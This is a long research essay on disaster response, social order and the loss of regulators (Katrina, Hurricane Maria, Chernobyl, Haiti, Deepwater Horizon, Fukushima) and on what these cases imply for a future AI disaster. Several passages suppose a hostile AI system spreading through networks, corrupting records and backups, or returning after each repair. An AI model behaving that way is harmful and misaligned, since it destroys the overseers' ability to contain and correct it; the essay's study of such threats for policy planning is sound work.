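One of Clarke's examples is a 1977 nightclub fire in Kentucky that killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the main room, and most queued calmly at two side exits. When smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front of them. Clarke blames the deaths on the building's layout and thinks more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

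Wartime bombing is a closer match for the AI scenario, because it went on for years and hit cities across whole countries. The US Strategic Bombing Survey studied German and Japanese cities and found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. But both countries still had governments that could ration food and police the streets, so the survey does not show how people behave after a government fails.

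The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli told Clarke that he could hardly name more than a few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies. Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no proper statistics. The finding also depends on Clarke's narrow definition of panic, which excludes bank runs even though they can destroy a bank. Cooperation at a fire exit is therefore only weak evidence about how people would respond to a failing payments system.

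Looting is also rare in US disasters, according to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006). When it happens, it is usually brief and secret, and neighbours condemn it. The main exception is St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, where large numbers of people looted openly. Quarantelli went there to find out why. The storm had destroyed most of the buildings and left the police and other agencies almost useless, so people did not expect the government to help them. They also had no idea when outside help would come. The island already had high crime and strong resentment over class and race. Hugo also did serious damage in Puerto Rico and the Carolinas, where there was no such looting, so destruction alone cannot explain what happened on St. Croix. This is only one case, but it shows that order can break down when several conditions coincide.

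### What happened in New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina was a harder test of social order than most disasters. Quarantelli treats it as an almost textbook catastrophe in his SSRC essay. It struck on 29 August 2005, and floodwater covered most of New Orleans after the levees broke. News reports soon described armed gangs controlling the city, and murders and child rape in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter. Tierney and colleagues write that the reports about the Superdome later proved groundless.

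Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006), in *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe*, studied how people in Louisiana behaved during the first three weeks after Hurricane Katrina. They relied mainly on fieldwork by the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, but also used government documents and a large database of media reports. They looked for new, improvised behaviour in hotels, hospitals, neighbourhood groups, rescue teams and the Joint Field Office, the headquarters of the federal response. Some people behaved antisocially, but cooperation was by far the main response, and most of the improvisation helped.

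JoHo's *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe by Rodriguez et al. (2006)*, a summary for students, describes what happened in the hospitals. They had stocked up on supplies and expected to be back to normal within four days. Then the flood reached their basements, where they kept food, water and fuel. Nurses fanned patients by hand as the buildings heated up, and people knocked down light poles so that helicopters could land on the roof of a parking garage. Private hospitals could arrange helicopters early, so some had been emptied while patients in public hospitals were still waiting.

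In one neighbourhood, a group of friends stayed behind with boats to rescue people. They became known as the Robin Hood Looters because they took food from abandoned houses. They agreed not to carry weapons. They passed survivors on to the police and the National Guard, who gave the group ready meals in return.

Cases like this make looting hard to count. Barsky, Trainor and Torres (2006), in *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, interviewed 64 people and organisations for the same research centre. A police officer at the temporary jail for looters estimated that 75% of looters had taken things they needed to survive, while an evacuee thought that 80% had taken luxuries. The jail had recorded 237 arrests by 28 September. Barsky and colleagues compare this with the 49 thefts and burglaries a day that New Orleans recorded in 2004, and suggest that crime fell. The comparison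 is weak because it compares arrests with recorded crimes, and because most residents had left the city. Barsky and colleagues also warn that disasters disrupt record-keeping and that some officers ignored looting.

*What Really Happened in New Orleans?* (Brezina and Kaufman, 2008) provides better evidence by analysing a survey of 680 randomly sampled evacuees, conducted from 10 to 12 September 2005. Most said that nobody had threatened them with violence, including most of those who had spent time in the Superdome, in the convention center or on the streets. People who had stayed in the city were no more likely to report threats than those who had fled before the storm. Many evacuees may still have had frightening experiences, and the survey could not include people who had died. But the results are hard to reconcile with the reports of a city ruled by gangs.

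### Elite panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that in disasters, officials and other powerful people may fear that the public will panic, may cause panic, and may panic themselves. The term "elite panic" now usually refers to officials doing harm because they fear disorder.

New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina is the best-known example. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, first prioritised search and rescue, but within three days of the hurricane she and the mayor ordered the police to pursue lawbreakers instead. Tierney and colleagues think this directly reduced the chances of people still waiting for rescue, although they do not estimate how many died as a result. Villmoare (2012), in *The Prison City of New Orleans*, traces the emphasis on law and order to largely unfounded rumours of gangs, rape and murder. Rumours also endangered residents directly. One evacuee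 told Barsky and colleagues that he had refused to leave his flooded apartment because of news reports about looting, until the police forced him out.

Fear of panic can also lead officials and companies to hide information. According to Clarke, during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the company did not tell residents or even government officials how serious the situation was, because it wanted to keep them calm.

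Clarke and Chess describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive". They support it with examples, including their research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, but examples can't show how often officials overreact. Some fear of disorder is reasonable, as St. Croix shows. The troops in New Orleans rescued people as well as guarding streets, and the New York Times reported that many survivors were relieved to see them.

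In an AI disaster, frightened officials might block messaging services to stop rumours, and so take away the tools people use to organise help. But they might also have good reason to shut down a network if a hostile AI system were spreading through it. Outsiders would struggle to tell at the time whether a shutdown was justified, especially if the government kept its evidence secret.

### Eleven months without full power in Puerto Rico

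Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and caused the longest continuous blackout in US history. All 3.3 million people there lost electricity, according to ASIS International's *Bringing Back Power to Puerto Rico* (2019). Rhodium Group (2018) estimates that utilities had restored 26% of the power supply just over a month later, and that 55% of the territory was still without power at the start of 2018. Good Morning America (2018) reported that crews reconnected the last neighbourhood after 328 days. Even then, the island of Vieques was still running on generators, and some homes needed repairs before they could have electricity (Associated Press, 2018).

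The official death toll was 64 for months, because it counted only deaths directly due to the storm. Researchers at Harvard University estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They asked 3,299 randomly selected households about deaths and compared the death rate with the previous year's (The Washington Times, 2018). They estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017 (Sheridan, 2018). Few people die in a sample of this size within about three months, so the estimate was very uncertain. *Estimating Mortality* gives the 95% confidence interval as 793 to 8,498.

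The government of Puerto Rico commissioned another study from George Washington University. It used death certificates and other records rather than a survey, and covered September 2017 to February 2018. PolitiFact (2018) reports that the researchers found 2,975 excess deaths, or 22% more deaths than they expected from earlier years, which implies that they expected about 13,500.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for a toll of about 1,100. It objects that the university calculated two scenarios and publicised only the one with more deaths. The scenarios differ in how they treat people who left Puerto Rico after the storm. If the researchers assume that these people stayed, they expect more deaths in normal times and attribute fewer to the storm. The larger figure is better in principle, because people who have moved away no longer add to the deaths in Puerto Rico, but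 it depends on an accurate estimate of how many people left.

Only about a tenth of the people who died in the first two weeks died on the day Hurricane Maria arrived, according to a survey of their families by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most deaths were due to conditions such as heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease, and poor access to medical care was a significant factor, according to preliminary findings (NIST, 2025). Blocked roads cut off just over half the population from hospitals. In the Harvard survey, families attributed a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted care (Scientific American, *Hurricane Maria Contributed to Nearly 5,000 Deaths, Researchers Say*). The risk of dying was highest in the poorest municipalities (GW Today, *GW Researchers*, 2018).

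Puerto Rico's institutions did not collapse, although many worked badly. Hospitals treated patients in damaged buildings, and many people had to try several before they got care. About 95% of schools lost power, for over 100 days on average, and one school had to ask students to bring their own water. Officials kept registering deaths well enough for the university to estimate the toll later, even though the official count missed most of it. Courts also kept working, and in August 2018 a federal judge ruled that the territory did not have the final say over its own finances, according to NPR's *Nearly a Year After Maria, Puerto Rico Officials Claim Power Is Totally* (2018). NIST found that businesses, schools and hospitals with emergency plans, backup power or money set aside resumed work faster.

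Puerto Rico avoided social collapse but did not fully recover. Outside help was essential, but it was slow and incomplete. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took on unprecedented roles in restoring the grid, and mainland utilities sent crews. NPR reports that this federal help ended in July 2018, while about 16,000 homes still had no electricity. In April 2025, chronic blackouts led the governor to declare a state of emergency. Coto (2026), in *Federal audit finds Puerto Rico awaiting billions of dollars nearly a decade*, reports that only a quarter of some $14 billion in federal money for the grid had arrived almost nine years after the storm.

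### Chernobyl and the end of the Soviet Union

A disaster can also weaken a state without interrupting most of its services. A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union broke up five years later. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote in *Turning point at Chernobyl* (The Japan Times, 2006) that the accident was "perhaps the real cause" of the break-up, more so than perestroika, his own programme of economic and political reform.

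The usual explanation is that the Chernobyl accident exposed official secrecy. The Cipher Brief describes how Moscow refused to give more information in the days after the accident became public, while the world was watching. *Chernobyl 30 years later* (2016) calls the accident a catalyst for glasnost, the policy that opened up the Soviet media. Once journalists could report on the accident, they could report on other failures too. Hot Air's *Did Chernobyl cause the Soviet Union to collapse?* (2013) cites the historian Kate Brown, who thinks Gorbachev expected honest discussion to solve the country's problems. But the public reaction to a terrifying accident was much harder to contain than an orderly debate in newspapers and workplaces.

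The accident also changed Gorbachev's views. The historian Zubok writes in *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster* that Gorbachev became convinced that the country was on the brink and needed another revolution. In September 1986, while praising the rescue workers, Gorbachev said that a new Chernobyl should happen every day to wake people up.

The Chernobyl accident may also have strengthened national movements. Much of the fallout landed in Ukraine and Belarus, but the central government in Moscow had made the decisions about the reactors. People who could not yet safely demand independence could protest about radiation, which gave them experience of organising against it. This probably mattered more in some republics than in others. Georgia also had a strong independence movement, although the accident affected it much less.

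Gorbachev had an interest in attributing the Soviet collapse to the accident, because that would make his reforms less to blame. In *Chernobyl, not Peristroika, Caused Soviet Union Collapse*, a reprint of his article, he denies that there was a cover-up, but the website's editors point to declassified documents that contradict him.

Other explanations give Chernobyl a much smaller role. Gaidar, who was acting prime minister of Russia soon after the break-up, traces the collapse to grain and oil in *The Soviet Collapse*. In his account, Soviet farms could not feed the cities, so the government paid for imported grain with oil exports and ran short of money when oil prices fell in the mid-1980s. Nye (2006), in *Gorbachev and the End of the Cold War*, blames economic failure and fading belief in communism. He thinks the Soviet Union would have collapsed even without Gorbachev, and that glasnost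 and perestroika only made it happen sooner. Cohen, in *Soviet Fates and Lost Alternatives*, argues that leaders could have reformed the Soviet Union and avoided the break-up.

If Nye is right, Chernobyl could have changed only the date of the Soviet collapse. Cohen's view is that the outcome depended on choices made in the late 1980s, in which case an accident that changed Gorbachev's mind could have mattered a great deal. The evidence that Chernobyl sped up glasnost is fairly good, but there is only weak evidence that it was the real cause of the collapse. The economy and the state's legitimacy were already failing, and nobody can rerun the period without the accident.

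### What separates disruption from collapse

The length of a disaster matters because savings, medicines and fuel run out. Most of Hurricane Maria's early victims died after the storm, when they could not get medical care. But Puerto Rico went 11 months without full power and did not collapse, so a long outage alone is not enough to cause social collapse.

Legitimacy affects whether people keep cooperating with a government that is failing them. On St. Croix, people already resented the social order and expected nothing from the authorities, and some of them began looting within days. The Soviet government kept functioning after Chernobyl, but it lost credibility it needed. Kemp's argument about inequality fits both cases. How much legitimacy is enough is less clear, because New Orleans also had deep poverty and a distrusted government, and most people there still helped one another.

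Outside help depends on how much of a country the disaster hits. Puerto Rico had about 1% of the US population, so there were roughly 100 Americans elsewhere for every Puerto Rican. If a disaster hit half of a country, there would be only one potential helper per victim, and if it hit 90%, there would be one for every nine victims. Victims get less help than these ratios suggest, because most people cannot repair a power line and governments can be slow to send those who can. Puerto Rico still waited 11 months for its power to be restored. Where a disaster hits can also matter more than how many people it affects. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti disabled much of the national government because it hit the capital.

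An AI disaster could be worse than a hurricane in this respect, because it could hit every region at once, along with the foreign countries that would normally send engineers, generators and food. It could also cut off phone service, so people would not know when to expect help, as happened on St. Croix. Nearly all the reassuring evidence comes from disasters that left most of the country, or at least the rest of the world, unharmed.

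But recovery might also be easier, because an AI incident that left buildings, roads and power lines intact would not require 11 months of construction. The most dangerous case is therefore an AI system that also damages equipment that takes months to replace, or that keeps returning after each repair. Few modern societies have faced anything like this without outside help, so the disaster research gives good reason to expect cooperation in the first weeks, but much less reason to expect it in the months after that.

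## How regulators are lost

The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed officials and wrecked almost every ministry. Governments can also dismantle a regulator in response to a disaster. The United States broke up its offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Japan abolished its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident. Other regulators have too little money or legal power to do much even before a disaster, or know only what the companies they oversee choose to tell them. An AI incident is unlikely to destroy a ministry's buildings, but it could wipe out the ministry's records, and people would ask why nobody had prevented it.

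### Haiti after the 2010 earthquake

The earthquake struck near Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, just before 17:00 on 12 January 2010. The government put the death toll at 222,570. United Nations (2010), a report to the Security Council, lists the National Palace, the Supreme Court, the parliament and all but one ministry among the buildings destroyed or badly damaged. A later U.S. government fact sheet describes 28 of 29 ministry buildings as destroyed, while Human Rights Watch describes the same 28 as "damaged or destroyed", which fits the earlier UN report better.

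The number of officials who died is much less clear. The Haitian government told the UN that up to a third of its 60,000 civil servants had died, or as many as 20,000 people. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the government lost between 20% and 40% of its civil servants, though "lost" might include people who left the country. Schwartz, in *Earthquake in Haiti*, disputes the official death tolls and writes that the government's claims varied from 17% to 30% and that it never gave anyone a precise list.

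The higher estimates are hard to believe, and the share of civil servants who died was probably well below a third. The Government of Haiti's *Haiti Earthquake PDNA* (2010), the official damage assessment, reports that 75% of civil servants worked in the Port-au-Prince area. If a third of all civil servants died, nearly all of them there, then about 44% of those in the area must have died. The assessment counts 1.5 million people as directly affected and over 220,000 as dead, or about 15%. Civil servants may have been in more danger than most people, because many were probably still in their offices. But the police lost 77 officers, according to the UN, out of a force of about 8,000, or about 1%, not counting officers who were still missing.

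The losses of individual oversight bodies are better documented. The National Procurement Commission, which regulates how the Haitian government awards contracts, lost its office and most of its files. Some procurement staff in the ministries were injured, and others left the country. The World Bank's *Emergency Development Policy Operation* (2010) describes the procurement system as barely effective in the following months. The commission recovered its server, and by July it had new offices and had restored its website, which listed bids and contracts. But its members' terms were due to expire in September, and the government had only just advertised for replacements.

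The timing was very bad, because donors had pledged nearly $10 billion and an emergency law passed in April let the government award contracts without open competition, which the procurement commission normally had to authorise. Even in 2008, before the earthquake, 56% of public procurement had gone through without competition. The World Bank worried about corruption, and the government responded by requiring the prime minister to approve each use of the faster procedures. This was better than no check, but the prime minister led the government that was spending the money.

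Haiti's state auditor, the Court of Accounts, also lost its offices and spent months collecting files and looking for new premises. The World Bank describes it in one place as operational with almost all its staff, and in another as weakened and unlikely to recover fully in the near future. Both descriptions may be fair, because an auditor that keeps its staff still depends on other institutions for the accounts it audits. By July 2010 the auditors had delivered their results for the 2007–08 accounts, but they received the next year's accounts late because the finance ministry had lost its building too.

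The UN mission in Haiti recovered faster than the Haitian government because it could draw on staff and offices outside the country. The earthquake destroyed the mission's headquarters and killed 101 UN staff (102 according to a later UN memorial page), including the head of the mission, his deputy, the acting police commissioner and the head of the elections unit. The secretary-general sent an acting head two days later. More than 300 volunteers came from UN headquarters and other peacekeeping missions, and the mission moved some of its work to an office in the Dominican Republic. The Haitian government had no second civil service to borrow staff from. It also lost part of its income, because it collected more than 85% of its revenue in Port-au-Prince and the earthquake had destroyed the tax directorate's offices.

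After the earthquake in Haiti, foreign aid replaced some of what the state had done, but most of it bypassed the state. UN News' *Give aid directly to Haitian institutions to build back better* (2011) reports that aid rose from $1.12 billion in 2009 to about $3.27 billion in 2010, and that about 99% of the relief aid went to humanitarian agencies, the Red Cross movement, charities and private contractors. Donors had reasons to avoid the government. According to the official damage assessment, people thought the administration was corrupt and unable to provide essential services even before the earthquake. But a ministry that receives no money cannot rehire staff or rebuild its records, so donors have the same reasons to avoid it the next year. The office of the UN special envoy, former US president Bill Clinton, argued for sending money through Haitian institutions to revive them.

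Clinton and the Haitian prime minister also jointly led a temporary commission to approve and oversee reconstruction projects. It was supposed to become a permanent Haitian authority after 18 months, but its mandate lapsed in October 2011. *Haiti* (Ramachandran, 2012) counted more than $9 billion in public and private money disbursed by the end of 2012, and found that not much had changed.

### The SEC's New York office

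The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, lost its New York office on 11 September 2001. The office's employees all escaped from the building, 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed after the twin towers. The office was the largest of the SEC's five regional offices, and its 334 employees covered 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Reopens Key Office in New York*.

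Investment Executive's *SEC needs a new home fast* cites a New York Times report that the SEC lost paper files for several hundred cases, including depositions and trading records. These cases included a broad investigation into how major brokerage firms had handled initial public offerings. The staff also lost their informal interview notes, which nobody had copied.

Two weeks later, the SEC's chairman gave Congress a more optimistic account in *The State of the Nation's Financial Markets* (Pitt, 2001). He said staff had retrieved all electronically stored documents within two days and begun to review every open case for imminent deadlines. The SEC's records of its examinations of securities firms were in a central database that the attack had not affected. For examinations still in progress, the SEC planned to reconstruct its records partly from the firms' own files, and to borrow examiners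 from Boston, Philadelphia and Washington. Pitt did not expect to lose any significant case.

Pitt had good reason to sound confident, because the people under investigation were listening. His prediction is also hard to check, because a case weakened by an investigator's lost notes would not appear on any list of lost cases. And reconstructing an examination from the examined firm's own files gives the firm a chance to leave something out. Still, the SEC kept working. Its staff worked from home and from federal prosecutors' offices until 15 October, 34 days after the attack, when SEC (2001) announced that the office had reopened in the Woolworth Building. By March 2005, the office had grown so much that it was leasing new space, according to SEC (2005).

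The SEC recovered within weeks, unlike Haiti's regulators, mainly because it had lost only a branch office, whereas Haiti had lost the centre of its government. The SEC's headquarters, other offices and legal authority were untouched, as was the rest of the US government. Congress quickly approved $40 billion in emergency spending, some of which the SEC hoped to use for rebuilding. Copies of records in another city also helped the SEC more than a stronger building would have.

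An AI incident could reverse this pattern. If an attacker or a malfunctioning AI system corrupted the central database and its connected backups, a regulator might keep its staff and offices but lose the kind of records that saved the SEC's work. Paper files in a regional office would then be the most valuable copies. Altered records could be worse than deleted ones, because staff would have to check every file before relying on it in court.

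### The US offshore drilling regulator

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was responsible for the safety of offshore drilling, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them. Stopping a dangerous project could therefore reduce the revenue MMS was supposed to collect.

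President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's conclusion that MMS had had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation in 1982. Senior staff also had a personal reason to stay on good terms with the industry. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, Brian told Congress that two former MMS directors had gone on to work for the offshore industry's trade association, one of them about 14 months after leaving.

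The interior secretary ordered the break-up of MMS in May 2010, while oil was still leaking and before the commission had reported. One new office took over revenue collection. By late 2011, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing and environmental reviews, while the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected rigs and enforced the rules. The title of the May 2010 order already named both bureaus, although NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental campaign group, attributes the separation to the commission's recommendation. When the commission reported in January 2011, it asked for reforms that went further than the split, to give regulators political autonomy and more technical expertise.

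The separation lasted almost 15 years. In April 2026, the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge the two bureaus again, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. The new Marine Minerals Administration handles both leasing and safety. Revenue collection remains separate, so the merger does not fully restore MMS.

The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* defends the merger as more efficient, since the two bureaus shared regional and headquarters locations but had separate managers, computer systems and support staff. The department also argues that the safety rules introduced after the spill are still in force, and that the spill's root causes were mainly company failures rather than the structure of MMS. It carries out about 12,000 inspections a year on nearly 1,300 offshore structures, or roughly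 nine per structure, and expects the merger to make better use of its specialists.

The department is right that companies made the immediate mistakes. The National Commission traced the blowout to errors by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it also found federal oversight weak and complacent and called for fundamental reform of its structure. A regulator's structure can make an accident more likely without directly causing it. The order also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, and the 2011 separation was meant to shield safety inspectors from similar pressure.

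*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that critics say the merger reverses key reforms. Senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). It is too early to know whether it will. The new director has a year from the date of the order to report on what the agency has done about safety and inspections, and serious offshore accidents are rare enough that several years without one would prove little.

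### Japan's nuclear regulators

Japan took longer to replace its regulator and changed more. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was supposed to keep the plant safe, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power.

In July 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. One regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had also learned of measures that the United States introduced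 after the September 11 attacks to help nuclear plants survive severe damage, but had not passed them on to TEPCO. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

According to Kurokawa's commission, the regulators had become captives of the companies they regulated, partly because the companies had more expertise. Economists call this regulatory capture. It can happen without bribery, because officials can come to share a company's view without noticing when they rely on its engineers to explain a risk and their ministry wants the plant to run.

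NISA was discredited but stayed in charge for 18 months after the accident, until the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced it in September 2012. In July 2012, the government restarted two reactors at the Ohi plant under provisional safety criteria, despite large protests. The NRA has five commissioners, who decide independently, and is attached to the Environment Ministry rather than the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Most of its first staff came from NISA. The law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that they would not worry about pleasing a future employer. In 2014, the NRA absorbed a technical support organisation, which roughly doubled its staff to about 1,000.

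The new regulator, the NRA, has been stricter. In 2013, it introduced standards that also applied to existing reactors, so companies had to improve old plants before restarting them. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, the first restarted under the new rules in August 2015, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024, the NRA formally rejected a restart for the first time, because the operator of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it. It also barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 to 2023 after serious security failures. TEPCO restarted a reactor there in January 2026.

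Slow reactor restarts do not prove that the NRA is a good regulator, since some reactors were too old to be worth upgrading, and courts and local governments delayed others. Industry critics think the NRA is needlessly slow, and anti-nuclear critics think its standards leave out too much, especially evacuation plans. But it has repeatedly refused things that powerful companies wanted, which NISA seldom did.

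Public opinion has only partly recovered. In a national Asahi Shimbun poll in February 2023, 51% supported restarting reactors and 42% opposed it, the first majority in favour since the accident. This may have had more to do with high energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine than with trust in the NRA. In a 2025 survey by Niigata prefecture, which hosts the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, about 60% of residents thought the conditions for restarting the plant had not been met, and nearly 70% worried about TEPCO operating it. Residents could distrust TEPCO and still trust the NRA, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the regulator.

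### Whether to abolish a failed regulator

The best argument for abolition is that some regulators are badly designed. A new director could not have removed the conflict between MMS's revenue and safety duties, and NISA would still have belonged to a ministry that wanted reactors to run. New leaders also find it easier to reopen old decisions, because they do not have to admit they were wrong. A regulator that had approved the existing reactors might have been reluctant to declare most of them inadequate.

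Abolishing a regulator also causes problems, which are worst during a disaster. Staff who are applying for their own jobs have less time to investigate, and the best of them may leave for better-paid work in industry. So may the people who know where the records are and which company engineers to call. A government may also be tempted to abolish a regulator just because this looks decisive, especially if the real problem was that the government had underfunded it.

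Neither Japan nor the United States shows the full harm of discarding a regulator's experts, because both moved most of theirs into new organisations. Japan's experience is therefore particularly useful for understanding what causes capture. If the problem had been mainly the habits of individual officials, a new regulator full of NISA's staff should have behaved much as NISA did. Its stricter record suggests that incentives and leadership mattered more. But Japan also passed a new law, and the public was watching closely, so nobody can say how much the reorganisation achieved by itself.

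The danger of losing expertise is probably greater for AI. The specialists who test advanced models for governments number in the hundreds at most, and developers would gladly hire them. If a government announced after an AI disaster that it was closing its AI institute, much of the staff could leave before parliament agreed on a successor. It would be safer to create the successor first and transfer people, records and legal powers on the same day. A similar Interior Department order from 2026 lets the two old bureaus keep their operational authority until the new director takes over each function, which should at least avoid a gap.

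Reorganising quickly also has advantages. Japan took 18 months to replace NISA and was left with a discredited regulator in the meantime. The United States began to reorganise within weeks, before it fully understood what had gone wrong. A compromise is to remove the obvious conflict of interest at once and leave other changes until investigators have reported.

### Too little capacity before the disaster

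A regulator that lacks money, staff and legal powers can do little in a disaster, even if the disaster leaves it untouched. If regulators could never have handled a major AI incident, their loss in the chain of events is almost certain, and protecting their buildings and records hardly makes it less likely.

The United States has no federal regulator for advanced AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, received $10 million for 2024. The federal government has also given up some of its powers. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on the training and safety testing of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order with immediate effect on his first day back in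 office, in January 2025, without a disaster having prompted it.

The United Kingdom has spent more but has not added legal powers. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that received an initial £100 million in 2023, and its budget has since been about £66 million a year. It has over 100 technical staff, which makes it one of the strongest government teams in the field. But it depends on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot block a release.

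The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them or have them withdrawn from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, had about 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them worked on the most advanced models. Nobody yet knows how the Commission would use these powers in an emergency.

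Developers' budgets are far larger. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had capital expenditure of $52.5 billion in 2024, which means it spent the equivalent of the US institute's $10 million for the year in less than two hours. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since Alphabet's money went mostly on data centres and equipment, and an aviation regulator does not need to spend as much as Boeing to inspect an aircraft. But a regulator does need enough skilled people to check the work, and developers can easily outbid it for them.

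Staff numbers matter most when many models need checking at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute has 40 people who can evaluate models, and that a thorough evaluation takes eight of them six weeks. The institute can run five at a time, or about 43 a year, which might be plenty in normal times. If an incident cast doubt on 20 widely used models, checking them all would take 24 weeks. Doubling the staff would cut this to 12 weeks, but only if developers handed over all 20 models promptly. Hospitals and banks that rely on the models could not wait that long, so officials would have to allow some models back into use without a proper evaluation.

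More money alone would therefore not solve the problem. The European Union has powers that the UK institute lacks, but its AI Office would find it hard to build the institute's level of technical expertise quickly. A government could pass an emergency law granting new legal powers in a week, but it could not train 100 model evaluators in that time. This is a good reason to build up staff before a crisis, even if politicians cannot yet agree on new powers.

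### Dependence on companies for information

A regulator with enough staff and strong powers can still be unable to act because it does not know what is happening. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, the US government had the legal authority to direct the response throughout, but it was responding to a much smaller leak than the real one. Officials said for weeks that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, and government scientists later estimated that the flow had started at around 62,000. BP controlled the underwater cameras, and outside scientists could not make good estimates until the company released some of the video in mid-May.

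Japan's newer regulator, the NRA, has had a similar problem, despite its independence. In January 2026, Chubu Electric admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant. The NRA had been reviewing the application for years and learned of the possible manipulation from a whistleblower. It suspended the review, which NISA might not have done. But it had not detected the problem itself, even with about 1,000 staff and decades of nuclear science to draw on.

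AI regulators are in a weaker position. A nuclear inspector can walk around a reactor, and outside geologists can study the same fault. An AI developer holds the model, the training data and the logs of the model's activity, and outsiders cannot reconstruct any of these. A developer may also use a model internally for months before anyone else knows about it, and officials can only ask about it if they have some reason to suspect it exists.

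This dependence would be most dangerous in a disaster. The developer might be the only organisation able to explain why its model was causing harm, but its lawyers might be advising it to admit as little as possible. Its engineers would be busy trying to contain the model, and its systems might have failed. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise ran into part of this problem when they faced an unfamiliar model.

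Reporting laws help, but they rely on companies to notice problems and describe them honestly. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The Hamaoka case suggests that this protection could be at least as valuable as the reporting rule, because a regulator that depends on a company for its data will sometimes learn the truth only from the company's employees.

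A regulator can also depend less on a company by getting information the company does not control. It can test models itself, keep copies of important models and logs where the developer cannot alter them, and collect reports from customers such as hospitals and banks. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For example, thieves may target a stored copy of a dangerous model, and a developer might reasonably object to giving its most valuable property to a government office with weaker security than its own. But if officials have only the developer's account, they cannot tell an honest mistake from a cover-up, and in the first days of a disaster they may have to decide whether to shut down the model before they know which it was.

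## Who takes decisions when ordinary oversight stops

An official needs legal power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Normally, a regulator acts under an ordinary law, tells the company why and hears its objections. When there is no time for that, or no regulator left, a government can use emergency powers instead. No country has used them in a large AI disaster. But researchers have measured how governments use them after natural disasters, and in June 2026 the United States improvised an emergency order against an AI company.

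### How emergency powers work

Nine in ten national constitutions have explicit rules for emergencies. A declaration usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive, and restricts some civil and political rights. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) compares these rules using six questions. Three cover how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent, and which events justify it. The other three cover the powers the government gains: whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend human rights, and restrict property rights and the media.

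A constitution is only part of a country's emergency law. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes the constitution as setting the most a government may legally do, and does not cover the powers that ordinary statutes grant. In the United States, nearly all emergency powers come from statutes.

In France, the emergency powers invoked after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris spread to other uses and outlasted the emergency, even though the government followed the rules on renewal. Under a 1955 law, the cabinet can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, after which parliament has to vote to extend it. Courts can review individual measures. Parliament extended the 2015 emergency six times, so it lasted almost two years. The authorities used it to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before an international climate summit, although the activists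 had no connection to the attacks. Just before the emergency ended, parliament wrote modified versions of several of the powers into ordinary law.

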